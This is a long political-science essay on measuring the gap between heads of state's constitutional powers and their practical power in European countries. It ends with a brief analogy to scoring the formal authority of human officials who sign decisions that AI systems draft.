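Other monarchs have been less successful. King Baudouin of Belgium refused to sign an abortion law in 1990. His ministers declared him temporarily unable to reign and signed the law themselves, and parliament restored him two days later. When Grand Duke Henri of Luxembourg announced in 2008 that he would not approve a euthanasia law, parliament amended the constitution so that laws no longer needed his approval. A count of refusals would include Baudouin's even though it didn't stop the law, and would miss Alois's threat, which may have stopped one.

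Authoritarian presidents are an extreme case. In *Why dictators veto*, Köker studies Kazakhstan and Russia, starting from the puzzle that presidents in such regimes still use their legislative powers even though there is no evidence that legislators pass bills against their wishes. In Belarus, Alexander Lukashenko vetoed nothing for six and a half years before using a veto in March 2019, and few people would take that gap as a sign of weakness. Vetoes are therefore more useful for comparing presidents who face parliaments that might defy them.

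### Vetoes, elections and parties

Köker's veto data cover the years 1990 to 2010 in nine of the ten former communist countries that joined the European Union in 2004 and 2007. Earlier studies had usually relied on indirect signs of presidential activity. Köker counted vetoes, court referrals and bills that presidents proposed, and analysed them with regression models for counts and for the timing of events. Köker then looked closely at 12 pairings of a president with a cabinet in Estonia, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia, drawing on 65 interviews with presidential advisers, politicians and national experts.

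Presidents elected by voters vetoed significantly more often than presidents elected by parliament. Vetoes were also more common under cohabitation, when the government consists of the president's opponents, and when relations between president and government were neutral. Presidents vetoed more when the government had few seats or when they had little party support in parliament. The number of parties in parliament made no significant difference. The results for court referrals and presidential bills were less clear, because few presidents have these powers and those who do seldom use them.

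None of Köker's five main hypotheses is about the constitutional score, so the study mostly explains when presidents use a veto they already have. But the case studies do show that one constitutional rule matters, the majority needed to override a veto. The size of the president's party in parliament mattered only when the party was in government or when an override took a large majority. A president whose allies hold 41% of the seats can prevent an override that needs three fifths of the votes, but not one that needs only a simple majority. The analysis therefore has to combine the score for a veto with the distribution of seats.

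By contrast, Tavits (2009), in *Presidents with prime ministers*, uses statistics and case studies from democracies across the world and finds that popularly elected presidents are no more active or contentious than those chosen by parliaments. Tavits argues that presidents' activity depends on political opportunity, meaning how strong the parliament and government are and which parties make them up. Presidents have more reason to act, and a better chance of success, when the government is weak or hostile than when they agree with a secure majority. Tavits also links direct presidential elections to a drop of about seven percentage points in turnout at parliamentary elections, so direct elections may have drawbacks even if they don't change how presidents behave.

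Köker accepts the part about opportunity but argues that popular election still has an effect. Presidential advisers said in interviews that a popular mandate gave a president more freedom and a reason to be visibly active before the next election. Indirectly elected presidents acknowledged that they depended on parliament and held back. Köker has the better evidence on vetoes in this region, because the study counts the vetoes themselves and the interviews supply a plausible reason for the difference. The finding may not hold in other regions, or for acts that voters are less likely to notice.

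### Ministers from outside the parties

Several scholars have used the share of non-party ministers in a cabinet as a sign of presidential influence. Parties like to keep ministries for their own people, so when a cabinet includes non-party ministers, the president may have insisted on them.

*Breaking the Parliamentary Chain of Delegation* (Amorim Neto and Strøm 2006) treats the choice of ministers as a game much like the railway example. The prime minister proposes a cabinet and the president can reject it. A prime minister who fears rejection includes people the president will accept. The model predicts more non-party ministers when the president has more power, and fewer when the prime minister expects to do well in an election. Amorim Neto and Strøm tested these predictions on 134 European cabinets from the 1990s, drawn from 12 semi-presidential and 12 purely parliamentary regimes. They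 found significant support for both predictions and for most of their more detailed hypotheses.

This is fairly clear evidence that constitutional power predicts conduct, but Semenova and colleagues discuss two reservations. Amorim Neto and Strøm measured presidents' power with an index of *legislative* powers, which is an odd choice for explaining appointments. The prime minister also may not be free to bargain, because he or she owes the job to an agreement among the coalition parties, whose leaders will already have divided up the ministries.

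Semenova and colleagues have since repeated the test on a much larger sample of 975 cabinets in 30 European democracies from 1945 to 2024. They used individual powers instead of an index, and separated whether a cabinet has any non-party ministers from how many it has if there are any, two questions that earlier studies had merged. They compare this to smoking, where the price of cigarettes affects how much smokers smoke, but many people would not smoke at any price. Similarly, Britain, Malta, Norway and Switzerland had no non-party ministers in the whole period, and a small change in the president's or prime minister's powers would probably not have changed that.

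The table gives their main estimates in percentage points, with the other factors in the model held constant:

| Power or condition | Chance of at least one non-party minister | Share of non-party ministers, if there are any |
|---|---|---|
| Voters elect the president | +17 | No effect |
| President can dissolve parliament | +15, marginally significant | +6 |
| Prime minister can dissolve parliament | No significant effect | −7 |
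| Minority cabinet | +13 | No effect |
| Caretaker cabinet, serving until a regular one takes over | +24 | +33 |
| Country became democratic in the 1970s or later | +44 | +11 |

If a president can threaten to dissolve parliament, a coalition that does not want an early election has a reason to accept the president's candidates, even if the president never carries out the threat. Semenova and colleagues estimate that introducing this power raises the average share of non-party ministers from 8.3% to about 15%, or a little over one extra minister in a cabinet of 20. They describe the analysis as causal, but it adjusts only for the differences between countries that they measured, and countries that give presidents this power may differ in other ways.

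They also reran the analysis with Doyle and Elgie's index in place of the separate powers. A higher score made it significantly more likely that a cabinet had a non-party minister, but it did not predict how many there were. The total score therefore carries some information about conduct, but it does not show the effect on the number of non-party ministers that appears when dissolution power is measured separately.

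The article's results section reports that cohabitation has no substantial effect on whether ministers are non-party, but its conclusion lists cohabitation among the factors that make non-party ministers more likely. The estimates better support the results section.

The argument fits some countries, such as Finland, but not others, such as Greece. In Finland the share of non-party ministers had been as high as 20%, and fell to 1% after the president lost the power to dissolve parliament. Greece had no non-party ministers before its president lost a similar power in 1986, but they averaged almost 27% afterwards. Losing the power may have changed very little in Greece, because its presidents were already largely ceremonial and could dissolve parliament only when there were signs of popular discontent with it.

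The share of non-party ministers can understate or overstate a head of state's power. In Iceland it is about 1%, even though until 1991 presidents actively pushed parties into majority coalitions by threatening to appoint a non-party cabinet under a prime minister of their own choosing. When the threat worked, the parties formed a government and no non-party ministers appeared in the data. In Spain the share averages about 19%, far above other monarchies, but the prime ministers chose these ministers without the king's involvement.

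Köker's case studies point to the same weakness. Governments in Central and Eastern Europe often appointed non-party ministers without the president's involvement, and presidents worked hard to place members of their own parties, whom this measure doesn't count. Non-party ministers are easy to count and there is a lot of data on them, but their number is an unreliable sign of what any one president did. The finding on dissolution is more persuasive because it concerns an average across many cabinets, where some of these errors should cancel out.

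### How governments end

Ending a government early is one of the most drastic things a head of state can do. For *Constitutional Power and Competing Risks*, Schleiter and Morgan-Jones (2009) assembled what was then the largest dataset on the survival of European governments, and the first to cover both east and west. They treated an early election and a change of government without an election as separate risks, since a constitution may make one easy and the other hard. They found that constitutional rules strongly affected these risks, and that presidents had a say in ending governments in many more countries than scholars had realised.

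Dissolutions are more frequent when the prime minister can call an election at will than when the decision needs the agreement of several people or belongs to the president. A prime minister who picks a good moment gets a fresh term, while a president with a term limit gains less. Giving the president more constitutional power over dissolution may therefore make it less frequent.

The evidence that the power to dismiss a government matters in practice is much weaker. Semenova and Dowding (2021), in *Presidential power effects on government and ministerial durability*, followed 195 cabinets and 2,042 ministers in 14 countries of Central and Eastern Europe between 1990 and 2018. According to the abstract, presidential powers shorten the life of cabinets, but in the results the power of dismissal on its own had no effect on how long cabinets lasted between elections. Neither did popular election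 of the president. A president's power to appoint certain ministers was associated with slightly shorter-lived cabinets, but only at the edge of statistical significance.

Cabinets lasted longer under presidents who held both powers. Semenova and Dowding expected this because a president who can bring in new ministers has less need to replace the prime minister. However, the obvious examples are Russia and Ukraine, and a result that depends on so few countries may partly reflect other features of their politics.

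Individual ministers stayed in office longer under presidents who had the power of dismissal. A president can remove the prime minister and keep the other ministers. A study that looked only at how long cabinets survived would wrongly conclude that the power made no difference.

Presidents with the same power can also use it very differently, which averages don't show. In the late 1990s Boris Yeltsin dismissed three Russian prime ministers, Viktor Chernomyrdin, Yevgeny Primakov and Sergei Stepashin. Croatian presidents had a power of dismissal throughout the 1990s but never used it before a constitutional amendment removed it in 2000. Austria's presidents have neither dismissed a government nor dissolved parliament since 1945, although Semenova and colleagues code them as free to do both. This coding is doubtful for dissolution, because article 67 of the Austrian constitution requires a proposal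 from the government. The law may therefore partly explain Austria's record, and researchers who overlook this clause will attribute the record entirely to convention.

We can learn little about monarchs from these tests. Semenova and colleagues put the dismissal powers of hereditary heads of state in parentheses, on the grounds that monarchs' position prevents them from using these powers. This is probably right for almost all of Europe, but it is an assumption about what monarchs do in practice, so the analysis cannot confirm it.

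The timing of elections can reveal presidential influence that a count of dissolutions misses. *Presidents, assembly dissolution and the electoral performance of prime ministers* tests whether presidents use their influence over early elections to help their party allies, using data on 190 elections in 18 European democracies. Semenova and colleagues estimate that prime ministers allied to a president with significant constitutional power over dissolution did better when there was an early election, by around five percentage points of the vote.

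### Power that is not in the text

The tests so far compare formal powers with formal acts. But presidents also give speeches, hold private talks with party leaders and let it be known that they no longer trust a minister. *The Elephant in the Room in Presidential Politics* (Grimaldi 2021) defines an informal power as behaviour that a political actor uses but that is not set out in a constitution or other written rule. If others come to expect the behaviour from every president, it becomes an informal institution, much like a convention.

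Grimaldi sorts informal powers into four types: substitutive, parallel, risk-taking and subverting. The type depends on whether the president has formal powers in the same area and how much public support the president expects for acting or for holding back. Researchers can find the formal powers in a constitution, but they can only roughly estimate the president's expectations from opinion polls. The typology is therefore easier to apply to a well-documented episode than to hundreds of country-years.

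Grimaldi classes European presidents as formally weak if they score below the European average of 0.214 on Doyle and Elgie's first index, prespow1. Sixteen of 28 do, seven of them in parliamentary systems and nine in semi-presidential ones. Some presidents will always fall below the average, however strong they all are, but the low average suggests that in much of Europe formal acts are only a small part of what a president can do.

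Grimaldi concentrates on weak presidents because Morgenstern and colleagues argue that presidents make up for weak formal powers by other means. Their starting point was that American presidents carry out their policies about as successfully as Latin American presidents with stronger formal powers.

If this is correct, a test that relates constitutional scores to policy success will find a weak relationship even if every score is accurate. But success rates could also be similar because presidents with few powers propose only what the legislature is likely to accept, and so succeed just as often while achieving less. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know what presidents wanted before they adjusted their plans, and records of that are rare.

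Personal standing is a further complication because it leaves office with the holder. Baturo and Elkink (2017), in *On the Importance of Personal Sources of Power in Politics*, use two Roman terms to distinguish the powers of an office (*potestas*) from the influence of the person who holds it (*auctoritas*). From 2008 to 2012 Vladimir Putin was Russia's prime minister, formally subordinate to President Dmitry Medvedev, but remained the country's leader. Putin had high approval ratings, and many senior officials, including Medvedev, owed him their positions. A count of Medvedev's decrees and dismissals would show how often he used the powers of the presidency, but not who made the decisions.

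Poland had a similar arrangement after 2015, when Jarosław Kaczyński led the governing party as an ordinary member of parliament and loyalists he had chosen served as president and prime minister. But the president, Andrzej Duda, still had formal power, and in July 2017 he vetoed two of the government's bills on the courts. In Mexico, the party boss Plutarco Elías Calles dominated three presidents in a row while holding a lower post or none, until Lázaro Cárdenas became president in 1934 and replaced Calles's supporters with his own. The earlier presidents had the same power over appointments but were unwilling to use it against Calles.

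Such cases show the risk of testing a score on a single officeholder. Comparing several presidents under the same constitution, or following one politician, such as Putin, through different offices, helps separate the power of the office from that of the person.

### Which powers predict conduct

Taken item by item, the evidence is uneven:

| Power | Does having it predict conduct? | Party conditions |
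|---|---|---|
| Veto | The override rule matters, but mainly in combination with seats | Vetoes are more common when the president's opponents govern or the government has few seats |
| President's power to dissolve parliament | Yes, for non-party ministers and the results of early elections | Prime ministers allied to the president gain from early elections |
| Prime minister's power to dissolve parliament | Yes, there are more dissolutions and fewer non-party ministers | Parties keep a tighter hold on ministries |
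| President's power to dismiss the government | Not for the life of cabinets, but ministers stay longer | Disputed; it may matter only under cohabitation |
| President's power to appoint ministers | Weakly | Coalition bargaining can outweigh it |
| Court referral and proposing laws | Too rarely used to tell | Unclear |
| Total score | Partly: whether a cabinet has non-party ministers, but not how many | Hidden by the total |

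The cohabitation entry in the dismissal row comes from a study by Jorge Fernandes and Pedro Magalhães. Semenova and Dowding cite it alongside other studies that found shorter-lived cabinets or no effect. The findings may differ because the power matters only when the president wants to remove the government. A president whose own party governs rarely has a reason to dismiss it, so pooling friendly and hostile governments in one analysis will dilute any effect.

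Elgie, in *The Institutional Approach to Political Leadership*, gives a more general reason why tests of institutions produce mixed results. Each institution works in combination with many others, so the same institution can lead to different outcomes, and different institutions can lead to the same one. For example, researchers have long disputed whether presidential democracies collapse more often than parliamentary ones, and studies using different countries, periods and methods have reached almost every possible answer. Elgie recommends specifying the effects of combinations of institutions in advance and then testing them.

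The obvious combination to start with is a head of state's power and the party situation in which they might use it, such as the rule for overriding a veto and the share of seats the president's opponents hold.

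## Computing the gap and explaining it

Maurice Duverger, the French political scientist who introduced the idea of semi-presidentialism, ranked seven European presidencies twice in 1980, once by the powers in their constitutions and once by the power their presidents had in practice. Freie Universität Berlin's *Semipräsidentialismus*, a course handout, puts the two rankings side by side:

| Presidency | By constitution | In practice | Change |
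|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 1 | 2 | Down 1 |
| Iceland | 2 | 7 | Down 5 |
| Weimar Germany (1919–33) | 3 | 3 | None |
| Portugal | 4 | 4 | None |
| Austria | 5 | 5 | None |
| France | 6 | 1 | Up 5 |
| Ireland | 7 | 6 | Up 1 |

The rank correlation between the two lists is 0.07, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means no relationship. France and Iceland account for all of the disagreement, since the other five presidencies come in the same order on both lists. Anckar quotes Duverger's verdict that the constitution's role in presidential power "remains secondary", but on this evidence the verdict fits two of the seven countries.

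Ranks also don't show how far apart heads of state are, so a fall of five places could be large or small. Elgie notes in *Duverger, Semi-presidentialism and the supposed French archetype* that Duverger compared 14 constitutional powers without scoring them and had no measure of practical influence.

Iceland's fall may partly come from a misreading of its constitution. Under Article 13, the president exercises authority through ministers, much as the Danish monarch does. *Althingi´s Keeper* (Thorarensen and Óskarsdóttir, 2015) found that the founding of the republic in 1944 hardly changed the constitutional role of the head of state, and it rejects the theory that the founding created a dual authority. If this is right, Iceland's president never had most of the powers that put the country second. France's rise can't be explained this way, because the French president does more than the constitution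 allows.

### Subtracting item by item

The most direct way to compute a gap is to subtract. For each power *i*, let *Lᵢ* be the score for law and *Pᵢ* the score for practice, both running from 0 to 1 on the same scale:

*gᵢ* = *Lᵢ* − *Pᵢ*

A positive gap means that the law grants more than the head of state could do in practice, and a negative gap means the reverse. The average over *n* powers is the net gap:

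*G* = (*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *gₙ*) ÷ *n*

Lithuania shows how a net gap can mislead. Elgie lists scores for European presidents on Shugart and Carey's constitutional items and on Siaroff's yes-or-no questions about practice. Four powers appear in both:

| Power | Law | Practice | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto | 0.25 | 1 | −0.75 |
| Decree | 0.25 | 0 | +0.25 |
| Forming the government | 0.25 | 0 | +0.25 |
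| Dissolving parliament | 0.25 | 0 | +0.25 |
| **Average** | **0.25** | **0.25** | **0** |

The net gap is zero even though law and practice differ on every item. Averaging the absolute gaps gives 0.375. Reporting the positive and negative gaps separately is better still, because it distinguishes unused powers from powers without a legal basis.

The Lithuanian gap of −0.75 is calculated correctly, but it is poor evidence about Lithuania because the difference in scales probably accounts for most of it. The president's weak veto scores 0.25 on a graded scale and 1 on a yes-or-no question. Coding errors also produce gaps. Elgie points out that Siaroff credits the Irish president with a veto, although the president can only send a bill to the Supreme Court for a ruling on its constitutionality. Subtraction would therefore wrongly suggest that the Irish president vetoes laws without legal authority.

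### Comparing a president with similar presidents

The second method needs no common scale. A researcher fits a line that predicts practice from law across many countries, and takes each country's distance from the line:

*Pⱼ* = *a* + *bLⱼ* + *eⱼ*

The residual, *eⱼ*, is positive if the president of country *j* has more power in practice than presidents with similar constitutions usually do. Its sign convention is therefore the opposite of the gap's.

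Elgie's tables contain enough data for a small example with 15 countries, using the most recent period that both sets of scores cover. If we leave out Siaroff's two points for how and when elections take place and rescale both totals to run from 0 to 1, the best-fitting line is *P* = 0.20 + 0.98*L*.

| Country | Law | Practice | Gap | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 0.13 | 0.86 | −0.73 | +0.54 |
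| Iceland | 0.28 | 0 | +0.28 | −0.47 |
| Austria | 0.10 | 0 | +0.10 | −0.29 |

France and Iceland stand out under both methods, as they did for Duverger. But the regression line is a weak basis for judging any president. Formal power explains only 11% of the variation in actual power, and even that depends on Ukraine, which scored high on both measures before its 2006 reforms. Without Ukraine, the slope is exactly zero, so each residual measures only how far a president's actual power is from the average. Iceland and Austria then have the same residual, −0.29, despite their different constitutions.

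A residual also measures only how far a country departs from the usual pattern in the sample. If every president in the sample had half the power that the constitution grants, all the residuals would be zero, and the shortfall would not show up. Residuals are useful for finding countries that need a closer look, but a researcher who wants to know whether an office has less power than it does on paper has to subtract the score for actual power from the score for formal power.

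### Austria, Denmark and France

The third method sorts each power into one of four groups: "in law only", "in practice only", "both" or "neither". It ignores differences of degree, but a power held only in law cannot cancel out one held only in practice. Three countries show how it compares with subtraction.

The scores below use V-Dem's answer options for both law and practice, so the scales match. They are hand-coded from the constitutions and the historical record, and are not V-Dem's published estimates. The law scores account for clauses that require a minister's proposal or signature. On appointments, 0.25 means the head of state chooses only the head of the cabinet and needs parliament's consent, and 0.75 means he or she chooses all the ministers with that consent. Parliament can vote out the cabinet in all three countries, which counts here as requiring its tacit consent.

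| Power | Austria: law | Austria: practice | Denmark: law | Denmark: practice | France: law | France: practice, friendly majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointing ministers | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Dismissing ministers | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Veto | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Dissolving parliament | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| **Average** | **0.23** | **0.15** | **0** | **0** | **0.23** | **0.67** |
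| **Net gap** | | **+0.08** | | **0** | | **−0.44** |

Austria's small positive gap comes entirely from the president's power to dismiss the government, which no president has used since 1945. The practice score for this power is 0.33, on the assumption that a dismissal would succeed only in special circumstances, such as a serious scandal.

Denmark's gap depends on how the coder reads the constitution. If the coder ignores the clauses on ministers, the law scores average 0.85 and so does the gap. The gap disappears when the coder applies them. Ignoring such clauses also raises Austria's gap to 0.46.

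But the Danish constitution does not specify which minister must sign, and a king once used a similar freedom. In March 1920 Christian X dismissed the prime minister, Carl Theodor Zahle, and appointed Otto Liebe. Unions threatened a general strike, and within about a week the king gave in and replaced Liebe. A coder who thinks a monarch could legally do this again should give Denmark a positive gap on dismissal and attribute it to convention.

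In France the gap is negative. Under article 8 of the constitution, the president ends a prime minister's term when the prime minister submits the government's resignation, but the text gives the president no power to demand that resignation. Yet Jacques Chaban-Delmas resigned in July 1972 because President Georges Pompidou wanted him to, although he had won a vote of confidence by 368 to 96 in May. Michel Rocard left in 1991 at Mitterrand's request. A prime minister could refuse to resign, but deputies who owe their seats to the president are unlikely to support the refusal.

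A friendly majority also lets the president choose the other ministers, even though the prime minister formally proposes them. The gap on the veto is small for the same reason. The president can ask parliament to vote on a law again only if the prime minister countersigns the request, and a loyal prime minister will do so.

The average law score for France is the same as for Austria, 0.23, although one president's strongest legal power is dissolution and the other's is dismissal. Anyone comparing only the totals would expect similar presidencies. Sorting the powers into groups shows the difference more clearly:

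| Power | Austria | Denmark, clauses ignored | Denmark, clauses applied | France, friendly majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointing ministers | Both | In law only | Neither | Both |
| Dismissing ministers | Both, or in law only | In law only | Neither | In practice only |
| Veto | Neither | In law only | Neither | In practice only |
| Dissolving parliament | Neither | In law only | Neither | Both |

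Researchers who code presidents' practical powers by hand risk mistaking a lack of information for a lack of power. Parliament of Australia's *Papers on Parliament No. 31*, which compares the formal and practical powers of presidents in twelve stable republics, remarks that the most telling sign of a president's powers was often a complete lack of information about them. This may well mean that a president does nothing, but it may also mean that ministers adjusted their plans to the president beforehand.

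### Carrying the uncertainty into the gap

Austria's entry for dismissal is the least certain in the table. One expert might think a dismissed chancellor would have to leave, since the president's act is legally complete, and score practice at 0.67. Another might think the outcry would force the president to back down, and score it at 0. The gap on this item is therefore between 0 and 0.67, and the gap across all four items is between 0 and 0.17.

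When both scores have standard errors, the standard error of the gap is

SE(*g*) = √(SE(*L*)² + SE(*P*)² − 2 × Cov(*L*, *P*))

The last term is the covariance of the two errors, which is zero if they are unrelated. Suppose that they are, and that Austria's law score has a standard error of 0.10 and its practice score one of 0.15. The standard error of the gap is then √(0.0100 + 0.0225) = 0.18, larger than either. A gap of 0.33 would have a 95% interval from −0.02 to 0.69, so we could not rule out that law and practice agree.

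V-Dem publishes what the calculation needs on the practice side, with a standard deviation, upper and lower bounds and the number of experts for most expert-coded scores. Constitutional scores usually come without an error estimate, but they can be uncertain too. For example, Elgie, applying Shugart and Carey's rules, gave Austria 0 for dismissal, although article 70 seems to support half marks or more. The simplest remedy is to have a second person score the constitution and use the difference between the two scores as a rough guide to the error.

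Two problems remain even with good standard errors. Experts who are unsure about practice may rely on the constitution instead, which pulls *P* towards *L* and makes the gap look smaller than it is. Random errors also inflate the unsigned gap, because they tend to cancel out only when the researcher keeps the signs. If law and practice agreed perfectly on every item but each gap had a standard error of 0.18, the average unsigned gap would still be about 0.14, so a gap of that size is no evidence that law and practice differ.

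### Anckar's study of text and practice

Anckar's conference paper *Measuring Presidential Powers* sets out to compare law and practice in all democratic semi-presidential countries between 1850 and 2025. Anckar again measures practice with seven V-Dem questions, and takes the constitutional data mainly from the dataset that Åberg and Denk published in 2024. Anckar first looks for presidents who are strong on paper but weak in practice, or the reverse, and then tries to explain the mismatches. Because V-Dem has a score for every year, Anckar can check whether a president's power falls when the opposition controls the legislature or when the prime minister comes from another party. The abstract reports no results.

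The design suits the question, but the constitutional data may cause problems. Åberg and Denk's Comparative Semi-Presidential Database covers 201 independent states from 1900 to 2021, while Anckar's period starts half a century earlier and ends four years later. The database mainly classifies countries, for example by whether only parliament can dismiss the cabinet (192 cases) or the president can too (689 cases). Subtracting item by item requires graded scores for vetoes, appointments and dissolution, which will have to come from another source.

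Åberg and Denk describe their classification as formal, and most of it comes from constitutional texts. But the Comparative Constitutions Project has no variable for whether the president appoints the prime minister, so they took it from V-Dem, which measures what happens *in practice*. If a researcher compares this item with V-Dem's scores, both will reflect experts' views of practice, and the gap will be too small. A president who can appoint the prime minister on paper but not in practice may not even enter the sample.

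Anckar's analysis spans both V-Dem's historical and its modern data. V-Dem advises caution with such analyses and warns that a change in a score where the two meet does not necessarily reflect a change in the country.

### What research on constitutional rights can contribute

Legal scholars have compared constitutions with practice for some time, but mostly on rights. In *Sham Constitutions* (2013), David Law and Mila Versteeg compared the rights that constitutions promise with the rights that governments respect, and sorted constitutions into four kinds. Strong constitutions promise many rights that governments respect, weak ones promise few rights and governments respect few, modest ones promise few rights but governments respect many, and sham ones promise many rights that governments ignore. Jerg Gutmann, Katarzyna Metelska-Szaniawska and Stefan Voigt later built a database of constitutional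 compliance for 175 countries from 1900 to 2020. It pairs rules on property and the rule of law, political rights, civil rights and basic human rights with data on how governments carry them out.

Pairing each rule with its own measure of practice applies directly to heads of state, and so does the fourfold table. The table distinguishes a president who has few powers and uses them all from one who has many powers but can use only a few. Some of the data are available in V-Dem's *Varieties of Democracy Dataset*, which includes expert ratings of both political practice and compliance with legal rules.

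The idea of compliance applies to constitutional rights but does not carry over to powers, because a right imposes a duty on the government, while a power only permits the head of state to act. A government that promises free speech and jails its critics is breaking the constitution, but an Austrian president who leaves a chancellor in office breaks no rule, and neither does a monarch who accepts a minister's advice. An index that treated every unused power as a failure to comply would wrongly score ceremonial presidents as the least compliant. With rights, the concern is that practice falls short of the text, whereas with powers it is more often that practice exceeds the text, because the head of state may then be acting without authority.

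### Party control of parliament

Duverger's main explanation for the gap was the president's relationship with the majority in parliament. It implies three different gaps:

- A president who leads the majority takes over the prime minister's powers, so practice exceeds the law.
- A president who faces a hostile majority can use only the powers that the constitution gives to the president alone, so the gap is close to zero.
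- A president who belongs to the majority but does not lead it cannot act against the prime minister, so the law exceeds practice.

France fits the first two very well. During cohabitation, the French president can no longer pick the ministers, remove the prime minister or count on a countersignature. Recalculating the hand-coded scores above for cohabitation lowers practice to the level of the law on all four items, and the net gap goes from −0.44 to 0. The constitution stays the same, so it cannot explain the change.

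But Duverger developed the theory from French politics, and Elgie doubts that it applies well to other countries. In Austria, Iceland, Ireland and Slovenia, the president is weak whoever has the majority. Ireland spent 24% of the years up to 2006 under cohabitation, slightly more than France's 21%. President Mary Robinson and the government had some tension in the early 1990s, but nothing comparable to the French experience. Party control seems to matter most where presidents already expect to govern.

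The effect of a parliament without a majority is harder to predict. Duverger thought that it weakens the president. Elgie contrasts this with Cindy Skach's argument that a weak and divided parliament tempts presidents to intervene and to exceed their constitutional powers. Ukraine fits Skach's argument, since it had minority governments for three quarters of the years up to 2006 and one of Europe's strongest presidents. Recent events in France fit Duverger's view. The National Assembly elected in July 2024 had no majority, and by September 2025 deputies had used their constitutional powers to bring down two of President Emmanuel Macron's prime ministers, Michel Barnier and François Bayrou.

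In *Cohabitation and Presidential Powers in Dual Executives 1850-2021*, Anckar and Sedelius design a wider test that covers all democratic republics with a separate president and prime minister. They plan to use several definitions of cohabitation, because a president and a prime minister from different parties may be old coalition partners. Constitutions rarely change when a cohabitation begins, so any change in V-Dem's practice scores is also a change in the gap. Comparing the same country over time is therefore much more convincing than comparing different countries. The test may still underestimate the effect, because V-Dem's instructions keep some party politics out of the scores.

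### Convention and dormant powers

Convention is the obvious explanation for a positive gap that persists whichever party governs, but researchers need evidence for it beyond the fact that the head of state does not use a power. Otherwise, "convention" just renames the gap without explaining it. Separate evidence could include statements by officeholders that they feel bound, or a hostile reaction when someone breaks the rule, as in the Danish crisis of 1920.

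It also helps to know when a convention took hold. *Replication Data for: How Parliamentarism Developed in Western Europe* (Davidsson, 2024) records government resignations and attempts to bring governments down in eleven countries, from the establishment of their parliaments until 2022. With these dates, a researcher could check whether the monarch's practical power fell before or after governments came to depend on parliament.

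Duverger attributed conventions to tradition and to the circumstances in which a country founded its regime. The Finnish president took over many of the Czar's powers, while Icelanders expected their president to be a figurehead like the Danish king, and parliament chose the first president. Elgie accepts that such beginnings matter but objects that "founding context" covers party politics, wars and personalities all at once. He adds that Duverger did not specify when it would produce a strong or a weak presidency.

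A convention against using a power can also weaken. Article 26 of Iceland's constitution lets the president refuse to sign a law, which then goes to a referendum. No president did so for sixty years, and Siaroff's scores, published in 2003, gave Iceland's president no veto. On 2 June 2004, President Ólafur Ragnar Grímsson refused to sign a law on media ownership, the first such refusal according to the Robert Schuman Foundation's *Presidential election in Iceland 28th June 2008* (2008). Parliament repealed the law in July instead of letting voters decide. Grímsson later refused to sign two laws on repaying British and Dutch savers after the Icesave bank failed, and voters rejected both. Óskarsdóttir, in *Is Iceland Developing Into a Semi-Presidential System?*, describes a more assertive presidency after the 2008 financial crisis.

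The text of article 26 was the same in 2003 and 2004. Either the convention collapsed when Grímsson tested it, or it had been weaker than people thought and the earlier score was wrong. There is no way to tell which from the record of use. For a power that has been dormant this long, a practice score of 0 is a guess about what would happen if a president tried to use it, and the range of uncertainty should be wide enough to include the attempt succeeding.

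Some powers are dormant because the occasion for them seldom arises. Fruhstorfer's *Presidential Power between Constitution and Reality* separates presidents' powers in ordinary situations from those in exceptional ones. Data from 46 countries suggest that the ordinary powers have more influence on presidential power. If so, a constitution that lists many emergency powers will get a high legal score and show a large gap in any normal year, even though the president could use all those powers in an emergency.

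### Public demand

Voters might also encourage presidents to exceed their legal powers by rewarding those who do. Finland is a good place to look for such demand because constitutional reforms in 2000 and 2012 left the president with little power beyond commanding the armed forces and leading foreign policy jointly with the government. In a survey of 1,521 Finns just after the presidential election of early 2024, 30% wanted the president to have more power, compared with 3% to 7% for parliament, the government, the prime minister and the parties. Asked whether the president should express political views in public even if they are divisive, 39% agreed and 51% disagreed.

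People who wanted a president both stronger and more outspoken tended to distrust parliament, the government and the parties. They were also over 20 percentage points more likely than other Finns to want a weaker prime minister. So they wanted, in part, to shift power from the prime minister to the president, which is what a negative gap would look like.

It is still weak evidence that public demand *causes* gaps. The survey measured what people wanted, not what the president could do, and someone who wants a more powerful president may want parliament to change the constitution first. The timing may have mattered too, since Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made the president's role in foreign policy more prominent. A test would need repeated surveys alongside yearly practice scores, to see whether demand rises before presidents do more or only after they have succeeded in doing so.

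Austria's convention of presidential restraint came closer to being tested in 2016, when Norbert Hofer of the Freedom Party promised to make active use of the president's dormant powers and won about 46% of the vote in the final round. Many of those voters probably chose Hofer for other reasons, such as immigration, but the result suggests that the convention depends on who wins the election. Of the four proposed causes, party control has the best support, because the French gap widens and narrows with the parliamentary majority while the constitutional text stays the same. This fits Tavits's argument about political opportunity.

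### When a gap is not a defect

A large positive gap can make a monarchy democratic. *Constitutional monarchies and semi-constitutional monarchies* starts from the observation that a powerful hereditary monarch is incompatible with democracy. If a country's constitution still grants the crown a veto, the convention against using it keeps lawmaking with people whom voters can remove. A monarch who closed the gap by vetoing bills would be acting undemocratically, even though the text of the constitution allows it.

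The gap also protects the monarchy. Elgie argues that European monarchies have survived because their monarchs play no substantive part in politics, and predicts a concerted move to abolish the monarchy if they tried to play one.

The argument is weaker for elected presidents. An Austrian president who dismissed a government would have both a legal power and a popular mandate, and one could reasonably say that voters elect presidents to use their judgement. If such a power goes unused, nobody knows whether it still works, and people may find out during a crisis. A country can avoid this by writing the convention into the constitution, but it then gives up a safeguard that might be useful if a government refused to leave office or parliament could not form one.

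Whether a gap does harm depends largely on who ends up with the power and whether anyone can hold them to account. In Denmark, ministers exercise the monarch's powers, and parliament can vote them out. In France, when the president's allies hold a majority in parliament, the president takes over powers that the constitution gives to the prime minister. A vote of no confidence can remove the prime minister but not the president.

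## Scoring what a human role may do when AI prepares the decision

A benefits officer who signs decisions drafted by an AI system is like a monarch who signs laws drafted by ministers. The signature makes the decision valid, but it does not show who shaped it. The officer holds a human role, which is a post with formal authority over decisions that an AI system prepares or makes. Laws, staff manuals and job descriptions set out the formal powers of such a role, so a coder can score those powers much as one scores a constitution.

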